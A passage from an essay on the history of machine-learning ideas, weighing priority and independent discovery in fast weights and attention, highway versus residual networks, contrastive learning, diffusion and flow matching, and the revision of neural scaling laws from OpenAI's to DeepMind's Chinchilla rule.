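One of the proof's authors is also the claimant, but anyone can check the proof. A more important limitation is that it covers only linear attention, a variant that needs less computation and that other researchers proposed in 2020, and not the softmax attention of the 2017 Transformer. Softmax weights depend on the exponential of each match between a query and a key, and no table of fixed size can store the keys and values in a way that gives exactly the same answer for every query.

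akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, follows Schmidhuber in drawing a line from the fast weights of 1991 to the Transformer. A mathematical relationship doesn't show that anybody travelled along it. The reference list of the 2014 attention paper includes the 1991 thesis of Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter and a 1997 article by the two of them, but nothing on fast weights. The fairest description is that Schmidhuber published a close relative of attention some 23 years early and that the later discoverers seem to have found theirs without it. The fast-weight papers were public all that time, so having the idea, or being able to read it, was not enough to make it useful.

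### Why very deep networks failed to train

Skip connections address a problem in training deep networks, which have many layers. Training calculates the gradient from the last layer back to the first, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, fifty layers shrink the gradient to about 0.000014 of its original size, and the early layers learn almost nothing. Hochreiter analysed this vanishing gradient in his 1991 thesis. Factors above one cause the opposite problem, an exploding gradient.

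By 2015, better starting values for the weights and a method of rescaling the signals between layers had made networks with tens of layers trainable, but adding more layers beyond that made them perform worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors on both the test pictures and the pictures it had trained on. The errors on the training pictures ruled out overfitting, in which a network learns its examples too closely and does badly on new ones, as the cause.

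The result is odd, because a deeper network can always do at least as well as a shallower one. It could copy the 20 layers and use the other 36 to pass the signal on unchanged. Training did not find such a solution. Kaiming He and his colleagues, then at Microsoft, argued that vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, since they had measured the gradients and found them healthy. Training for three times as long didn't help. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not explain why.

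### The highway layer and the residual layer

Both remedies of 2015 make it easy for a layer to pass its input on. In May, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) added a gate to each layer. For a layer with input *x*, the network calculates a gate *T*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which sets the mixture of *x* and *H*(*x*), the output of an ordinary layer. Each number in the vector has its own gate. In December, He and colleagues added the input to the layer's output with no gate, so their layers only have to learn the residual, the difference between the desired output and the input.

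| | Highway layer (May 2015) | Residual layer (December 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | *T*(*x*) · *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*(*x*)) · *x* | *F*(*x*) + *x* |
| Extra parameters | The gate's weights | None when input and output have the same size |
| Can the shortcut close? | Yes, as *T*(*x*) approaches 1 | No |
| Published effect of depth | Very deep networks train, but no gain in accuracy beyond 100 layers | Accuracy rises up to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and 152 on ImageNet |

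If the input is 5 and an ordinary layer would output 2, a highway layer with its gate at 0.25 outputs 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25. A residual layer with *F*(*x*) = 2 outputs 5 + 2 = 7.

Srivastava and colleagues first wrote their layer in a more general form with two separate gates, *T* · *H*(*x*) + *C* · *x*. Setting both gates to 1 gives the residual layer, *H*(*x*) + *x*, which is in that sense a special case of the highway layer. But in their experiments they tied the gates together with *C* = 1 − *T*, so the two could never both be 1. The tied version comes closest to the residual layer when both gates are one half, which gives (*H*(*x*) + *x*)/2. This halves the signal on the shortcut at every layer and leaves less than one part in 10¹⁵ after fifty layers.

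The tied highway layer is also a special case of the residual layer, because it equals *x* + *T*(*x*) · (*H*(*x*) − *x*), where the second term is *F*(*x*). The algebra can't settle who invented what, because the answer depends on whether one considers the gate the invention or an unnecessary addition to it.

The experiments differ more than the formulas. Srivastava and colleagues compared networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits. Plain networks trained much worse as they got deeper, while highway networks trained only slightly worse. In July they published a longer study, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), in which the 100-layer highway network reached a training loss more than a hundred times lower than a plain network of similar size. They had also got networks of more than 1,000 layers to start learning. But when they switched off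 layers one at a time in a trained 50-layer network, about 60% of them made no difference to its performance on the digits. On CIFAR-10 their 19-layer network was more accurate than their 32-layer one, 92.5% against 91.2%, though it also had nearly twice as many parameters.

Kaiming He and colleagues showed that adding layers could make residual networks more accurate. Their error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110, then rose to 7.93% with 1,202. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error from 27.9% to 28.5% but lowered a residual network's from 27.9% to 25.0%. A combination of six residual networks, some of them 152 layers deep, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for only 3.57% of the test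 pictures.

A follow-up paper from He's group, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), added highway-style gates to a 110-layer residual network and reported that plain shortcuts worked best. With a single gate, opening the shortcut shuts down the layer beside it, so the network can't get the full benefit of both. The result supports the view that removing the gate was a real improvement. But the test wasn't neutral, because the rest of the network had been designed around plain shortcuts. Schmidhuber disputes the paper's conclusions.

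### Was the work concurrent?

Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as "Concurrent with our work", but the first highway paper appeared seven months before their paper on residual networks. By December, when theirs came out, they knew both highway papers well enough to cite them, list their results, and use one as evidence that plain networks get worse with depth. On dates alone, the residual layer can't count as an independent discovery.

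Some evidence suggests that Microsoft's researchers reached the idea independently. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had already reported the trouble with added depth in an earlier paper, so they didn't need Schmidhuber's group to point it out. They also started from a different question, which was why a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one it should have been able to copy. But the reasoning in a paper may not be how the researchers reached the idea, and nobody has published dated notes showing when Microsoft first tried an ungated shortcut. Even if Microsoft never borrowed the formula, the news in May that networks with hundreds of layers could train was a useful hint. Ideas moved the other way too, since the highway experiments set their starting weights with a method that He's group had published in February 2015.

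Schmidhuber (2025) returned to the dispute in *Who invented deep residual learning?* with a timeline of about 100 references, noting that an article on residual learning had become the most cited scientific paper of the century. Schmidhuber argues that He's network, known as ResNet, is a highway network with its gates held open, and that the principle goes back to Hochreiter's thesis and to long short-term memory (LSTM), the recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM has a memory cell that keeps its old content and adds new content to it, so the signal survives over many time steps. In the 1997 version, the old content passes on with a weight of exactly 1, as in a residual layer. A 1999 version added a forget gate, which can reduce that weight.

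The highway papers credit LSTM as their inspiration, and the outside survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) agrees that additive information flow existed before ResNet and that the forget gate works much like a residual connection. This is good evidence that the principle is older than ResNet, but weaker evidence for the claim to ResNet itself. An LSTM carries information across time steps, and somebody still had to apply the principle to the layers of an image network and show that the extra depth improved its accuracy.

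By 2014 the principle was widely known. The June 2014 translation paper from Montreal introduced a simplified recurrent unit whose new state is (1 − *z*) · old state + *z* · candidate state, where *z* is a gate. With layers in place of time steps, this is the tied highway formula, published eleven months before highway networks. In July 2015 Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves at DeepMind also published a network with LSTM cells running through its depth, which Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged as a similar model. If Schmidhuber's group had kept highway networks secret, DeepMind would still have published much the same idea within about two months.

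There is less evidence that anyone else was about to remove the gates. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) dates both architectures to the same year and derives them from one principle, that successive layers refine the same features instead of computing new ones. But the paper appeared a year after ResNet, and a simplification is much easier to derive once someone has shown that it performs better.

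## Did contrastive learning and diffusion models have several origins?

Contrastive learning is a way of training a network on unlabelled pictures. Five well-known versions came out between May 2018 and February 2020, but the later ones built openly on the earlier ones. Image generation offers better evidence of independent discovery, because in 2022 three groups published nearly the same training method within a month.

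### Matching two views of one picture

In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of a picture, for example by cropping it in different places and changing the colours. A neural network turns each view into a vector. Given the first view, it has to pick out the second from among many other pictures. Position and colour are little help because the program has changed them, so the network has to use whatever the two views still share, such as a dog.

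The usual loss is called InfoNCE:

*L* = −log [ exp(sim(*q*, *k*₀)/*τ*) / Σᵢ exp(sim(*q*, *kᵢ*)/*τ*) ]

Here *q* is the vector for the first view and *k*₀ is the vector for the second. The vectors *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on belong to other pictures, called negatives. The sum includes *k*₀ and all the negatives. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, usually by their cosine. The temperature *τ* is a small number that exaggerates the differences between similarities. The fraction is a softmax, so it gives the probability the network assigns to the right match.

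Suppose the matching view has a similarity of 0.8 and two negatives have similarities of 0.2 and 0. With *τ* = 1, the matching view gets a probability of about 50% and the loss is 0.69, while with *τ* = 0.2 the probability is about 94% and the loss is 0.07. Training lowers the loss by pulling the two views' vectors together and pushing the negatives away.

### Memory banks, queues and large batches

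In May 2018, Zhirong Wu and colleagues published instance discrimination, which treats every picture as its own class. In July, Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals at DeepMind published contrastive predictive coding, in a paper that gave the InfoNCE loss its name. Their network had to distinguish the true continuation of a sound recording, or the true next patch of a picture, from a set of wrong ones.

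Networks learn more easily from the task when it includes many negatives, but computing thousands of new vectors at every training step takes a lot of memory. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. The last column below shows how well a simple classifier recognised ImageNet pictures after being trained with labels on the finished network's vectors.

| Method | First public version | Source of the negatives | ImageNet accuracy |
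|---|---|---|---|
| Instance discrimination | May 2018 | Memory bank with one stored vector per picture | 54.0% |
| Contrastive predictive coding | July 2018 | Other patches in the same batch | 48.7% (different network) |
| MoCo (Facebook) | November 2019 | Queue of the latest 65,536 vectors | 60.6% |
| PIRL (Facebook) | December 2019 | Memory bank | 63.6% |
| SimCLR (Google) | February 2020 | The rest of a batch of 4,096 pictures | 69.3% |

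The vectors in a memory bank become outdated because the program refreshes each one only once per pass through the data, while the network keeps changing. Kaiming He's MoCo kept only recent vectors and computed them with a slowly changing copy of the network, so that they stayed comparable. SimCLR stored no vectors and used very large batches, which needed far more hardware.

The two methods of 2018 are the best candidates for a multiple discovery. They appeared about nine weeks apart, from groups with no author in common, and both drew on noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen had published in 2010. But one method was trained to tell pictures apart and the other to predict the next patch, so a strict historian would count two discoveries. Neither group was the first to use this kind of loss, since Kihyuk Sohn had published essentially the same formula in 2016,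 using labels to determine which pictures matched.

After 2018, the record shows ideas about contrastive learning spreading from paper to paper. MoCo presented its queue as a remedy for the faults of earlier methods. MoCo and PIRL came out three weeks apart, but from the same company. SimCLR acknowledged that nearly all of its components had appeared before, and credited its accuracy to the way it combined them. It found that stronger colour changes and a small extra network between the vectors and the loss both helped. Within four weeks, Facebook added the extra network and SimCLR's blurring of pictures to MoCo, trained it for longer, and reached 71.1% accuracy with ordinary batch sizes. A rival could copy these choices in days after reading about them, but might have spent much longer finding them by trial and error.

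### CLIP, ALIGN and the X-ray paper before them

The two views can also be a picture and its caption, as in CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. One network encodes the picture, another encodes the text, and the two are trained together to match each picture with its own caption. The trained system can sort pictures into categories for which it had no labeled examples, by comparing each picture with sentences such as "a photo of a dog". Google published ALIGN, which works the same way, 37 days after OpenAI announced CLIP.

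OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and Google trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion noisier ones. Their best models scored 76.2% and 76.4% on ImageNet without using its labelled training pictures. Google's researchers discussed CLIP in their paper, but they could hardly have collected the data, trained the model and written it up in the 37 days after CLIP's release. If OpenAI had kept CLIP secret, the public would probably still have had an equivalent by mid-February.

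A Stanford group had published the idea before either company, however. Its October 2020 paper introduced ConVIRT, which matched medical images, mostly chest X-rays, with doctors' reports on them. OpenAI's researchers described CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT. ConVIRT used a few hundred thousand pairs, less than a thousandth of the number in CLIP's collection. CLIP and ALIGN are therefore evidence that two rich companies can scale up a published idea at about the same time. Neither company released its training pairs, so a group that had read the papers would still have needed to build its own collection.

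### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, the program takes a real picture *x*, mixes it with random noise *ε*, and asks the network to work out the noise:

*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x* + √(1 − *aₜ*) · *ε*

The number *aₜ* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, so the picture is almost pure noise at late steps. If a pixel has the value 5, the noise is −1, and *aₜ* is 0.64, then the noisy value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. A network that guesses the noise correctly can recover the 5. At high noise levels, many pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the best guess is a blurry average of them. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes each step of generating a picture as estimating the clean picture, then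 producing a slightly less noisy version of the current one. The program adds a little noise at every step except the last.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published the diffusion approach in March 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. They took the idea from physics, where diffusion gradually destroys structure. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, at Berkeley, developed it further in June 2020. Their paper, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the task of guessing the noise added to an image, and its pictures were good enough to compete with those from the best generators of the time.

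In July 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford took a different approach. They trained a network to estimate the score, the direction from any point in which the data become more probable most quickly. Their program generated pictures by moving along the score with some random jitter, first at high noise levels and then at low ones.

The two networks learn the same thing, because the score at a noisy point is the average noise that could have led there, divided by −√(1 − *aₜ*). If the average in the pixel example is −1, the score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. It is positive because the noise had pushed the value down. Ho and his colleagues pointed out this link in their paper and used it to choose their loss, so their work was not independent of the Stanford paper.

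In November 2020 Yang Song and five colleagues showed that, when the steps become infinitely small, both methods follow the same kind of equation with different settings. In Song and Ermon's version, the picture keeps its full strength while the noise grows until it hides the picture, whereas in the Berkeley version the picture fades as the noise grows.

The two lines were not entirely separate even at the start. Sohl-Dickstein's 2015 paper cites the 2005 article in which Hyvärinen introduced score matching, and Song and Ermon could have read the 2015 paper. Sohl-Dickstein also co-wrote the unifying paper, as did Ben Poole and Diederik Kingma, whom he had thanked in 2015. The two lines were probably largely separate routes to closely related methods, and the people behind one of them helped to connect them.

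### Five years on the shelf

More than five years passed between Sohl-Dickstein's paper and Ho's. Some work on the idea continued in that time, including a 2017 paper by Florian Bordes, Sina Honari and Pascal Vincent on learning to generate samples from noise, which Ho cites. But most researchers in image generation were working on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones.

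Anyone could read about the diffusion method in 2015, but no large laboratory built a strong image generator from it before 2020. If Sohl-Dickstein had kept it secret, his rivals would have lost almost nothing in those years.

The gap is also evidence that rediscovery can be slow. Song and Ermon's method, the closest to an independent second version, came four years and four months after the first. Hardly anyone thought the idea worth pursuing, and that protected it better than secrecy protects most ideas. A company that had understood the value of diffusion models in 2015 might have had years without competitors. But perhaps it couldn't have used that time well, since the delay may have been partly due to the need for better networks and faster chips, which came later.

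### Three versions of flow matching in a month

The unifying paper of 2020 also showed that a diffusion model can generate pictures without adding fresh noise at each step. Each starting point then follows a fixed path, described by an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that gives the velocity at each position and time. Other researchers were already training networks to supply such velocities directly, in models called continuous normalizing flows, but training was slow because it required simulating whole paths repeatedly.

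In September and October 2022, three groups found that they could skip both the diffusion process and the simulation. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), at the University of Texas at Austin, published *Flow Straight and Fast* on 7 September and called their method rectified flow. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), at New York University, published *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* on 30 September. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), most of them at Meta, published *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* on 6 October.

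All three let the designer choose a path from noise to data and train the network to predict the velocity along it. The simplest path is a straight line. The training program draws a noise value *x*₀, a data value *x*₁ and a time *t* between 0 and 1. A point that moves from one to the other at constant speed has

position *xₜ* = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁, and velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀.

The velocity is the rate at which the position changes with *t*. If the noise is 2, the data value 6 and the time 0.25, the position is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, and the velocity is 6 − 2 = 4. The network receives only the position 3 and the time 0.25, and its loss is the square of the difference between its output and 4. If this were the only pair of noise and data values, the trained network could be used to move from 2 to 6 in four steps of 0.25 at velocity 4.

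With many pairs, the lines cross. A line from noise 4 to data 0 also passes through 3 at time 0.25, but with velocity −4. Position and time don't determine which line a point is on, so the network minimizes squared error by predicting the average velocity, which is 0 if the two lines are equally likely. The network's paths are therefore no longer straight. But at every place and time, points moving at their average velocity carry the same net amount across as points moving at their separate velocities. The network's paths therefore have the same distribution of positions as the straight lines at every moment, and at time 1 they reproduce the data. All three papers prove a version of this result.

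The versions are not identical. Lipman and colleagues end each line in a tiny cloud around the data value, whose width *σ* is close to zero. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden allow any smooth path but used a curved one in their experiments, cos(π*t*/2)*x*₀ + sin(π*t*/2)*x*₁. For the same noise value of 2, data value of 6 and time of 0.25, this gives:

| Version | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow, straight line | 3 | 4 |
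| Flow matching, straight line with *σ* = 0.01 | 3.005 | 4.02 |
| Stochastic interpolants, curved path | 4.14 | 7.51 |

Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden also wrote the loss differently. For a target velocity of 4 and a prediction *v*, the squared error is (*v* − 4)² = *v*² − 8*v* + 16. They minimised the equivalent of *v*² − 8*v*, which omits the constant 16 and so is still lowest at *v* = 4. For straight paths from standard Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023) confirms that flow matching and the first round of rectified flow are equivalent.

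Each group also made its own contribution. Liu and colleagues trained a second network on the first one's own pairs of noise and output, which straightens the paths, and a straight path needs only one step. Lipman and colleagues tested their method on large image collections. On ImageNet images 64 pixels wide, their straight-line version produced images closer to real ones on a standard measure than a score-based diffusion model with the same architecture did, and it needed 162 runs of the network per image instead of 436. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden tested theirs on small artificial problems and tabular data, and worked out how their velocity relates to the score. All three papers share the central idea, but a company that hid any one of them would also have hidden something the other two lacked.

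### How independent were the three groups?

Liu and colleagues' paper came first, and its original discussion of related work doesn't mention the other two. In revised versions of their papers, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden list the others as "Co-incident works", and Lipman and colleagues write that the other two groups concurrently "arrived at similar conditional objectives". Researchers have an interest in calling a rival's earlier paper concurrent, but outsiders also describe the work as concurrent. *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) attributes the idea to "multiple concurrent works" and cites all three.

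The dates support independent discovery. All three papers went to the 2023 ICLR conference, which closed to submissions on 28 September, three weeks after the first preprint appeared. A group could have read the Texas paper and adjusted its own in that time, but it would have struggled to develop the theory and run the experiments from scratch.

The groups' earlier work is stronger evidence, because it shows that each approached the idea from a different line of research. Lipman and three of his four co-authors had published a method with similar paths in July 2022, but its gradients were biased when it trained on small batches. Eric Vanden-Eijnden had worked on turning one probability distribution into another since at least 2010. The Texas group had been studying random processes that must end at a chosen data point, and wanted one method that could turn noise into pictures or human faces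 into cat faces. One group could still have picked up a hint from another in conversation before September, and published papers can't rule that out.

All three papers built on the same 2018 work on neural ODEs and on the diffusion models of 2020, so they resemble the two results on prime gaps. Still, no two of the papers share an author, and each proves the main result in its own way. This is the clearest case of multiple discovery among the methods discussed so far.

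If the Texas group had not published, the New York paper would have made the central idea public 23 days later. The gap was that short partly because of the conference deadline, as with the captioning papers of 2014. The estimate also applies only to a discovery made in September 2022. The unifying paper on diffusion models had been public since November 2020, and Liu and colleagues complained that its mathematics had made learning ODEs needlessly complicated. A company that noticed the simpler approach in early 2021 and kept it secret might have had it to itself for well over a year. Three discoveries in one month show that the idea was within reach by then, but they don't show how long it had been within reach.

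### Where the method went

Flow matching spread quickly through ordinary publication. By March 2023 Albergo, Vanden-Eijnden and Nicholas Boffi had fitted the Texas group's straightening procedure into their own theory. They proved in *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) that straightening changes the paths but not where they end, if the network has learned the velocity perfectly. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), whose first author is Lipman, credits all three papers and lists large systems that use the method for images, video, speech, proteins and robotics.

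The list kept growing in 2025. *Demystifying Transition Matching* (2025) cites flow-based generators of video, protein structures and three-dimensional shapes. Singh and Lagun at Google DeepMind extended the New York version in *Latent Stochastic Interpolants* (2025). Mathematicians were still working on the theory in October 2026, and *Setting Things Straight* (2026) examines whether a second round of rectified flow produces straight paths.

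Some later papers don't credit every group that discovered flow matching. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) cites only the Meta and Texas papers when it introduces the method. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) attributes it to Lipman's group alone, although it defines the path with a general interpolant, as the New York paper does. A reader who relied on that citation would think that only one group had discovered flow matching, which is one of the best-documented cases of simultaneous discovery in AI.

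## Who found the neural scaling laws, and why were they revised?

Researchers worked out the scaling laws over almost thirty years, whereas three groups found flow matching within a month of each other. The version of the scaling laws that most influenced industry contained an error, and rival labs followed it for two years.

A scaling law is a power-law relation between a model's loss and its size, its training data or its training compute. For size, the simplest form is

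*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)ᵅ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and researchers fit the constants *N*₀ and *α* to measured losses. In 2020, OpenAI estimated that *α* was 0.076 for language models. At that value, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.95. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a company can train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

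### Learning curves before OpenAI

In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new network on 60,000 handwritten digits. In *Learning Curves* (1993), they varied the number of training examples *l* and modelled the test error as *a* + *b*/*l*ᵅ, where *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. From three smaller runs, they predicted that the new network would have less than half the error of the old one after training on all 60,000 digits, and the full run's result was close to the prediction. They offered the method as a way to discard poor designs early, not as a reason to build bigger networks.

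Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu did this on a far larger scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they divided a training set into portions, the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and searched for the model size that did best on each. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. A better network design lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Their review of earlier measurements starts with a language study from 2001 and doesn't list the Bell Labs paper.

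The Baidu group tied model size to data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the two separately, on six collections of pictures and three of text. Their largest text model had 41 million parameters and their largest text collection 100 million words, and they went down to 1/4,096 of that size and 1/32 of that data. Apart from a correction for models too small to learn anything, their formula was

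error = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *D* is the amount of data and *E* is the error that no model can remove. For ImageNet, they fitted it to models of at most a sixteenth of full size and at most an eighth of the data. It predicted the errors of the larger combinations to within 4.5% on average.

### OpenAI's rule for spending compute

Four months after the first version of that paper, OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

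Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. Compute *C* is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, so a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens. They found that the best model size grows as *C*⁰·⁷³ and the best number of tokens as *C*⁰·²⁷. By this rule, most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model, and training should stop long before the loss levels off.

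According to a footnote in OpenAI's paper, a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared after OpenAI had finished its work. Only OpenAI can confirm that, but its joint formula for model size and data differs in form from Rosenfeld's, which makes copying unlikely. The two groups therefore probably discovered the joint law independently, though both had read the Baidu paper.

However, OpenAI's work wasn't independent of Baidu's. Kaplan and colleagues list the Baidu study among the closest to their own. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, was the first author of Baidu's 2016 Deep Speech 2 paper, which had already shown power-law gains in speech recognition from more data.

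### Why did Baidu's result have less effect?

Baidu's paper came out two years before OpenAI's. It described steady, predictable returns and stressed "the importance of continued computational scaling", but it set off nothing like the race to build larger language models that followed OpenAI's paper. Several differences between the papers may explain this.

Baidu's result was harder to act on than OpenAI's. The exponent for Baidu's word-level language models was 0.066. If that trend continued with no floor, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues mainly recommended using their curves to find faults in training, set accuracy targets and decide whether to collect more data. They had no rule for dividing a compute budget, whereas OpenAI's paper gave one that a manager could apply directly.

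Baidu's language models were also recurrent networks. The larger ones were harder to train, and their error rose above the trend until the researchers tuned them further. OpenAI's Transformers showed no sign of deviating from the trend.

But the biggest difference was probably that OpenAI acted on its own result. The idea had been available to anyone, including Baidu, for two years. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in their study, and it showed rivals that the extra scale produced abilities people wanted. This is an inference from the papers and their timing, but if it's right, the announcement effect influenced rivals more than the published formula did.

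### Ten times the compute

In March 2022 DeepMind published a different rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways:

- At each level of compute, they found which of their runs had reached the lowest loss. This gave an exponent of 0.50.
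- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted a formula of the same form as the 2019 one, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ, to all the runs. This gave 0.46.

An exponent of one half means that model size and data should grow equally. The gap between 0.73 and 0.50 looks small, but it compounds:

| Compute grows by | Parameters (OpenAI) | Tokens (OpenAI) | Parameters and tokens, each (DeepMind) |
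|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times |

DeepMind tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, and comparing it with its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
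| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute, as 6*ND* | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied language tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

By the rule of thumb, Chinchilla used 17% more training compute than Gopher, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. With only two large runs to compare, nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the new split between model size and training data. But Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted from hundreds of smaller runs that the smaller model would perform better, and it did so by a wide margin while needing less compute to run.

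### How the error spread

Between the two papers, several companies trained models on similar amounts of data. OpenAI's GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher each used about 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, used 270 billion tokens. The four teams shared a mistake that had spread through publication, but a historian who saw only the models might conclude that they had independently found the best amount of data.

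They didn't follow the formula closely. If 300 billion tokens were right for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's exponents would imply about 450 billion for MT-NLG. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the habit to both the scaling law and GPT-3's training set-up. Judging by the arithmetic, copying the set-up seems to have mattered a good deal.

OpenAI's own trends contradicted each other, a public clue that something was wrong. Its compute law had the loss falling as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, but its rule for data added tokens so slowly that, under its data law, the loss could fall only as about *C*⁻⁰·⁰³. With enough compute, the first law would predict a lower loss than the data could support. Kaplan and colleagues put that point at 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that it might mark the best performance a Transformer language model could reach. If data had grown as *C*⁰·⁵ instead,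 the data law would have allowed a fall of *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸, and the contradiction would nearly have vanished.

Another clue was in the 2019 paper, where Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the combination of model size and data that reaches a given error with the least compute. Their fitted values for their largest text collection imply that model size should grow as *C*⁰·⁵⁷. But their two smaller collections imply exponents of 0.70 and 0.82, so a reader in 2020 had no strong reason to trust 0.57 over OpenAI's higher figure.

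### Where the error came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and it usually decays towards zero by the end of a run. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs stopped while the rate was still high, which made their loss worse than necessary. In June 2024 two papers showed that the schedule was at most a small part of the explanation.

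Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, blamed the way OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in a model's vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without it. This makes little difference to the count for a large model but a big difference for a small one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 10 million other parameters has about 10 million more in its embeddings, while a model with a billion others has only 47 million.

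They then used DeepMind's loss formula to simulate 20 models in OpenAI's size range, and counted parameters as OpenAI had. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73, even though the simulated models followed DeepMind's law. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they were excluded.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced OpenAI's experiment and corrected it in stages, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

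| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because OpenAI had already adjusted its published figure for batch size, the number of tokens processed per step. Its unadjusted figure was 0.88.)

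Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For some small models this was longer than the best complete training run, so they had to train for too long just to finish warmup. Small budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of data, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. DeepMind had blamed the decay schedule, but changing it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last row reaches 0.50 without any decay. DeepMind's exponent was right, but its explanation of OpenAI's error was mostly wrong.

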